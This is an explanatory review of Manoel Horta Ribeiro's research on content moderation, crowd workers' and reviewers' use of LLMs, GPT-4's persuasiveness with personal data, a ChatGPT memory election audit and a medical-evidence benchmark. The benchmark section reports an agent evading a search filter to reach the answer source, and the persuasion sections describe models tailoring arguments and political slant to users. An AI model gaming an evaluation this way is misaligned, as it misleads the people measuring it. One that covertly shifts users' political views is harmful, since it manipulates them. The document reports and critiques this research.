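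Some of the first week's improvement must come from people commenting less. The 28-day result is more encouraging because violations stayed down while commenting seemed to recover. That recovery is uncertain because the interval includes a loss of 10 comments.

In threads with 20 comments or fewer, deletion also prevented about 0.9 later violations by participants other than the comment's author. It had no significant effect in longer threads, and hiding comments had no significant effect anywhere.

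These estimates hold only near the thresholds. Comments scoring far above the deletion threshold have no similar comments that Facebook left alone, so the study cannot measure the effect of deleting a blatant threat. It also cannot show what would happen if Facebook lowered the threshold and deleted milder comments. Facebook usually hid comments just below the deletion threshold, so the study compares deletion with hiding rather than with taking no action.

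Another problem is that the study counts a violation only when Facebook acts on a comment, so people who learned to word their threats in ways the software missed would appear to have reformed.

### Stopping bad posts before they appear

Facebook group leaders can also moderate posts before they appear, by requiring approval for every post. *Post Approvals in Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) examined 233,402 groups between March and July 2021, of which 8,767 turned this setting on. Groups tended to do so after rapid growth and a sudden increase in reported or deleted posts. The team matched them with groups that had looked similar over the previous four weeks but had not changed their settings.

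Groups with approvals published fewer posts, but each post drew more comments, reactions and reading time, and members reported fewer posts. Leaders did not spend significantly more time in the group on average, although they did in larger groups. Groups that turned on approvals also tended to appoint more leaders.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues take this as a sign of higher quality. But leaders were filtering out the worst posts, so it does not show that members learned to write better ones. Comments per post could also rise because members had fewer posts to comment on. Matching cannot rule out that leaders who chose post approvals were also making other efforts to improve their groups.

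The Reddit study has a stronger design. In *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, Horta Ribeiro, Lewis and colleagues (2024) tested a tool that checks a draft as the user writes it. Moderators set the rules, for example that a title must end with a question mark, and the tool can show a message, block the post or flag it for review. Over 63 days in 2023, the researchers randomly gave or withheld the tool among 97,616 people posting in 33 subreddits.

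People with the tool started 5.7% fewer posts and submitted 13% fewer, but more of their posts were still up after 72 hours because far fewer broke the rules. Moderators had fewer reports to review by hand, although the number of posts they themselves removed did not change significantly. The posts that stayed up drew more engagement, and users were no less active in the subreddit afterwards. Newcomers and veterans benefited about equally.

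Randomisation rules out self-selection within each subreddit, but the 33 subreddits had volunteered. The effects varied widely between subreddits and were largest where moderators wrote many rules or had relied heavily on AutoModerator, Reddit's tool for removing or flagging posts after submission. A community with few clear rules might therefore gain little.

### Working with the companies

Horta Ribeiro could not have done the last three studies from outside the companies. Facebook's classifier scores are private, outsiders rarely see comments that the software deletes immediately, and only Reddit could turn on a feature for a random selection of its users. The studies of banned communities and influencers used data that anyone could collect, and the teams released their data and code.

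The drawback of this access is that other researchers cannot rerun the Facebook analyses on the original records, so they have to trust the company's count of violations and its account of how its thresholds work. They also cannot know whether a company would have allowed a damaging result to appear, although the comment study reported that hiding comments, a measure Facebook uses widely, had no detectable effect on behaviour. Data from companies other than platforms can pose the same problem. The Parler team could not share Nielsen's records, and the journal exempted them from its data policy.

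The research also had financial ties to technology companies. Cheng worked for Meta, and Horta Ribeiro did most of the post approvals study as an intern there. He also held the Facebook fellowship, and West's lab received gifts from Facebook, Google and Microsoft. These ties don't show that the results are wrong, but they are a reason to want independent replications, which only the companies can make possible.

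Horta Ribeiro writes in his research statement that this work changed Meta's practice. He says the post approvals study led the company to extend approvals to comments and prioritize features that make approving posts easier, and that the comment study led Facebook to consider later rule-breaking when it judges whether moderation succeeds. The statement is meant to promote his research, and outsiders cannot check these claims against Meta's internal decisions.

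In the same statement, he argues for studying moderation in universities because they have "the openness and rigor necessary to develop sound research". The Facebook studies published methods and results that might otherwise have stayed inside the company, but not the data.

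## What has he found and argued about large language models?

Horta Ribeiro's work on LLMs began with a threat to his own field, computational social science. Researchers in the field pay crowd workers to write texts, label data and take part in experiments, on the assumption that a person does the work. That assumption became doubtful after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

### Crowd workers who used ChatGPT

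Around 1 June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West reran part of the 2019 telephone-effect experiment for *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid workers a dollar to cut a medical abstract down to about 100 words, a task that is tedious for a person but easy for ChatGPT. The researchers needed human writing, so a summary by ChatGPT would have been useless to them.

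General-purpose detectors did badly on these texts. GPTZero, for example, detected only six of ten summaries that the team had generated with ChatGPT. The team therefore trained its own detector on 128 human summaries from the 2019 experiment, the 16 original abstracts and 320 summaries by ChatGPT. This detector classified 99% of the held-out texts correctly, and 97% when the abstracts were also excluded from its training.

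The new sample had only 46 summaries from 44 workers. The detector flagged 21 summaries (46%) when the team required a probability above 50% that a summary came from an LLM, and 15 (33%) when it required 98%. The paper's estimate that 33–46% of workers used an LLM comes from these two results. The 95% interval around the higher figure runs from 31% to 61%.

The team also recorded keystrokes and pasting, which the detector did not use. Workers typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the detector classified all five as human. Thirteen pasted summaries had little text in common with the original abstract, and the detector flagged ten of them. One would expect both results from a working detector, but five typed summaries are too few to show that it rarely flags summaries workers wrote themselves.

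Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ran a much larger follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023). They first gave the task to 168 workers on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research, and again estimated that about a third used LLMs. They then randomly split 720 workers into nine groups to test two kinds of deterrent. One was a request not to use LLMs. The other made LLMs harder to use, either by showing the abstract as an image or by disabling copy and paste.

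With no deterrent, the estimated rate of LLM use among workers was 27.6%. A direct request not to use LLMs, combined with an image, lowered it to 15.9%, and a direct request combined with blocked pasting had about the same effect. A vaguer request to write "in your own words" made little difference. Asking workers afterwards whether they had used an LLM was unreliable. Only 11 admitted it out of 31 against whom the team had near-certain evidence, such as an impossibly fast finish or leftover text from the ChatGPT website.

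Preventing LLM use also had drawbacks. Summaries that the detector attributed to LLMs kept 40% of the abstract's essential keywords, compared with 31% for human summaries, though they were also more similar to one another. People asked directly not to use LLMs kept fewer keywords. Blocking copy and paste also removes one of the best clues that someone has used an LLM despite being told not to. Researchers who study how people write still need to forbid LLMs, but those who only want good summaries have little reason to.

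All these rates were measured in the summer of 2023, on a task that suited LLMs unusually well. The team noted at the time that new tools could read images, so images have presumably become a weaker deterrent since then.

### Peer reviewers who used it too

In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) studied the same question in scientific publishing. They ran GPTZero on the reviews for the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference, and estimated that reviewers had used AI for at least 15.8% of them.

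They then compared AI-assisted reviews with other reviews of the same paper when the scores differed. The AI-assisted review had the higher score in 53.4% of these pairs, compared with the 50% expected from an even split. Among papers close to the acceptance threshold, those with an AI-assisted review were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers without one. Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out that AI users received better papers, but lenient or hurried reviewers may be more likely to use AI, and they might have given high scores anyway.

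### Debating GPT-4

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, asked whether an LLM can change people's minds in conversation, and whether it does so better when it knows something about them. They recruited 900 people in the US through Prolific between December 2023 and April 2024. (A preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), had reported almost the same main result before the last debates were finished.) The experiment worked like this:

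1. Participants gave their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.
2. The website randomly paired each of them with GPT-4 or another participant and drew one of 30 propositions, for example that students should have to wear school uniforms.
3. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5. Only then did they learn which side they had to argue, which was also random.
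4. The two opponents debated in writing for ten minutes, with an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion.
5. Participants rated their agreement again and guessed whether their opponent was human.

In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's answers from step 1, and GPT-4 was instructed to use them to be more convincing. This made four conditions of 150 debates each.

The team reversed the ratings where necessary so that a higher number always meant agreeing with the opponent. The main result is an odds ratio, which is easy to misread. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose that 30% of people who debate another person end up above a certain level of agreement with their opponent. Their odds are 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or 0.43. GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds by 81.2%, which would bring them to 0.78, a 44% chance. The last column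 of the table applies this calculation to each condition, using the same invented 30% baseline.

| Opponent | Change in odds (95% interval) | Chance, if 30% with an ordinary human |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −15.7% (−42.2% to +23.0%) | 27% (20% to 35%) |
| GPT-4 | +21.9% (−16.2% to +77.3%) | 34% (26% to 43%) |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% (+26.0% to +160.7%) | 44% (35% to 53%) |

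Only the last row differs significantly from debating an ordinary human. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, which does not mean that it persuaded 64.4% of the participants. Its average advantage was 0.36 points on the five-point scale. In the other three conditions, people tended to move towards the side they had been told to argue, and part of GPT-4's advantage came from preventing this.

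#### The correction

Because of a calculation error, the original paper also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal data than without it (P = 0.04). Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues corrected this in *Author Correction* (September 2026). The odds were 48.7% higher with the data, but the confidence interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6% and P is 0.07.

The numbers have barely changed, and they still suggest that personalisation helps. But this was the only comparison that isolated the effect of the data on GPT-4, and it no longer supports a firm conclusion. GPT-4 with a profile beat ordinary human debaters in the experiment, but it is unclear how much the profile contributed. The corrected text still includes the claim that GPT-4 used personal information "more effectively than humans", which is hard to defend when the information made no significant difference to either.

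The correction may also explain a puzzling result in the original paper. GPT-4's arguments had much the same style with and without personal data, and the team guessed that the model had chosen different issues to raise. It may have, but the texts would also look alike if the data had little or no effect.

Other researchers still use the result as evidence of personalisation. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, for instance, cites the 81.2% figure to show that a chatbot can adapt its arguments to a user and shift their judgement. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can shift a user's judgement, but not that it can adapt its arguments to them.

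#### Other limits

The human debaters were paid amateurs who often argued for something they didn't believe, and those given a profile of their opponent had only minutes to use it. When the team kept only the human debaters who agreed with their assigned side, GPT-4 with personal data still outperformed them, with odds 122.8% higher, though the confidence interval for that smaller sample is very wide, from 6% to 367%. The experiment included no professional campaigners, who might have done better.

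Participants recognised GPT-4 about three-quarters of the time. Those who thought they were facing an AI agreed with it more, perhaps because losing to a machine is easier to accept, or perhaps because good arguments made them suspect one. Adjusting for these guesses reduced the main effect only slightly, to 70.2%.

On the topics where people held the strongest opinions, the estimate was 64.2% and not statistically significant. Each group had too few debates to conclude from this that strong opinions make people harder to persuade. Participants gave their second rating right after the debate, so the study did not measure whether the change lasted.

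### What larger trials say about personalisation

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had about 85 times as many participants (76,977) and covered 19 LLMs and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts made it up to 27% more so, while personalisation had a smaller effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. These results suggest that, for AI propaganda, who trains or instructs a model matters more than how much information it has about its audience.

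In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for candidates in US, Canadian and Polish elections. The conversations shifted voters' preferences more than video advertisements typically do. The chatbots relied mostly on evidence and factual claims, some of them wrong, rather than psychological tricks. This fits the debate experiment, in which GPT-4 used far more analytical language than human debaters, who told more stories and appealed more to common ground with their opponents.

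The two larger studies are consistent with the corrected result of Salvi and colleagues, whose interval easily includes a small benefit from personal data, but they make a large benefit less likely. This fits earlier work by Hackenburg and Margetts, who found, according to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models (2024)*, that messages GPT-4 had tailored to as many as nine personal attributes worked no better on average than a good generic message.

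The survey also argues that researchers should ask which kind of personalisation works best, rather than whether it works, because personalising a message gives more options than writing a generic one. The argument has some merit, since knowing that someone is a 40-year-old graduate gives little idea of why they oppose school uniforms. In another experiment that the survey describes, GPT-4 responded to each participant's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory. Belief fell by about 21%, and the effect lasted at least two months. That experiment does not isolate the value of personalisation either, but responding to someone's reasons is a more promising form of it than guessing from demographics.

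### ChatGPT before the 2026 midterms

In these experiments, researchers told the model to persuade. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), an audit by the Algorithms+Elections Project just before the US midterm elections of November 2026, looked at what happens when people simply ask ChatGPT about politics. The project belongs to CITP, the Princeton center with which Horta Ribeiro is affiliated. The CITP Blog's repost credits the Center and no individual, so the findings should be attributed to the Center rather than to him.

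Most audits of chatbots send questions through a programming interface, so they miss ChatGPT's memory feature, which draws on a user's past conversations. The 2019 YouTube crawler had a similar limitation because it never logged in.

This audit used the real accounts of 160 people in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Between 31 October and 3 November, a browser extension sent each question four times from each account, twice with memory on and twice with it off, so each participant served as their own comparison. The questions covered the Senate candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for.

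Two LLMs, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1, rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). The models received all four answers to a question together, in random order, with no indication of which ones had used memory.

ChatGPT's answers to the same question can vary even with memory off. The project therefore measured how much more a memory-on answer differed from a memory-off answer than two memory-off answers differed from each other. The extra difference was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Answers with memory also shifted 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party.

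These averages are small, and individual cases vary a lot. One Democrat in Michigan, who cared most about protecting democracy, got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and scored −3. The judges found only two such endorsements among 576 answers to questions about how to vote, both with memory on. The slant seems to come from what an answer emphasises. In a note on the audit for Nieman Lab, Tameez (2026) also quotes the finding that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

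The AI judges are the weak point. If a judge leans to one side by the same amount on every answer, the lean cancels out when the project subtracts one answer's score from another's. A judge that reacts to particular content is a bigger problem. For example, an answer that mentions the user's job or town reveals that memory was on, regardless of what the judge has been told. Two models trained on similar text may also share an idea of what counts as neutral, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between a Democrat and a Republican would be. The effect is a tenth of a point, so even small errors of this kind matter.

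Even with memory off, ChatGPT can often see a user's name and approximate location, so the measured effect may understate the full effect of personalisation. The researchers call their results preliminary and expect the numbers to change. They measured the slant of answers, not how anyone voted.

### Can AI agents summarize medical evidence?

Horta Ribeiro and his Princeton colleague Aleksandra Korolova jointly supervised a study of a different risk, that people will rely on incorrect medical conclusions from AI. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) built SciConBench, a benchmark they released in June and had expanded to 9,214 questions by October. Each question comes from a Cochrane review, in which experts gather the studies on a medical question and write a conclusion. The AI must search the web and reach its own conclusion.

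An agent can cheat by finding the Cochrane review itself, so the team built a "clean room" that filters such pages out of the search results. The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro once got around the filter by recalling a review's identification number and requesting the article from another database. The team then closed that route.

An LLM scores each answer by splitting it into individual facts and comparing them with the review. Precision is the share of facts that the review supports, with a penalty for contradictions. Recall is the share of the experts' facts that the answer covers. F1 again combines precision and recall, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

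The main test used 268 reviews published after January 2025, too late for any of the eight systems to have trained on them. The systems were GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, two OpenAI research agents, two Perplexity systems and the open-source DR Tulu. OpenAI's o3-deep-research scored highest, with 0.337 in the clean room and 0.508 when it could find the reviews. All eight are old by late-2026 standards, and a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 0.411 in the clean room.

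Access to the answer did not guarantee a good score. The team also tested three products that could freely find the reviews:

| Product | F1 | Answers with at least one contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Google AI Mode | 0.361 | 59% |
| Google AI Overview | 0.384 | 56% |
| OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians | 0.522 | 51% |

In 18 of the 20 logs that the team read closely, the agent made errors in drawing its conclusions, such as overstating evidence described in the studies as very uncertain. Fewer of the failures came from searching.

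The low scores make the answers look worse than they are, because a true statement counts against an answer if the Cochrane review doesn't mention it. Even two doctors agreed on only 69% of the labels for precision. The experts' own conclusions score 0.95, but that is mostly a check that the scoring works. A fairer comparison would be with a second team of experts who answered the same questions without seeing the review, but the study has no such team. The contradictions are more worrying than the F1 scores, because a patient could act on one.

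### His views on generative AI

In an interview with Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Horta Ribeiro said that "a lot of things that exist in society rely on friction". He gave the example of voice scams, saying that imitating someone's relative on the phone used to take skill, but now anyone can clone a voice. He said people have to think about what to do, but offered no remedy.

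The crowd-work experiment is a small test of the same idea. Blocking copy and paste restores some friction, and combining it with a direct request not to use LLMs cut their use by nearly half. Determined workers still used them, and scammers have far more to gain than someone earning a few pounds for a summary.

He does not treat every use of AI as a problem. In their study of preventing LLM use, Veselovsky and colleagues warn against equating such use with cheating, and ask whether a text counts as synthetic if its author used a spellchecker. In the interview, he said attitudes to AI-generated content are partly cultural.

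He and his co-authors are firmer about persuasion. Salvi and colleagues want platforms to take the threat of AI-driven persuasion seriously and develop measures against it. They suggest, for example, having LLMs write personalised replies to disinformation for the people most likely to believe it. The conspiracy experiment gives some reason to think this could work, but a platform that tried it would be persuading its own users with the technique the paper warns about.
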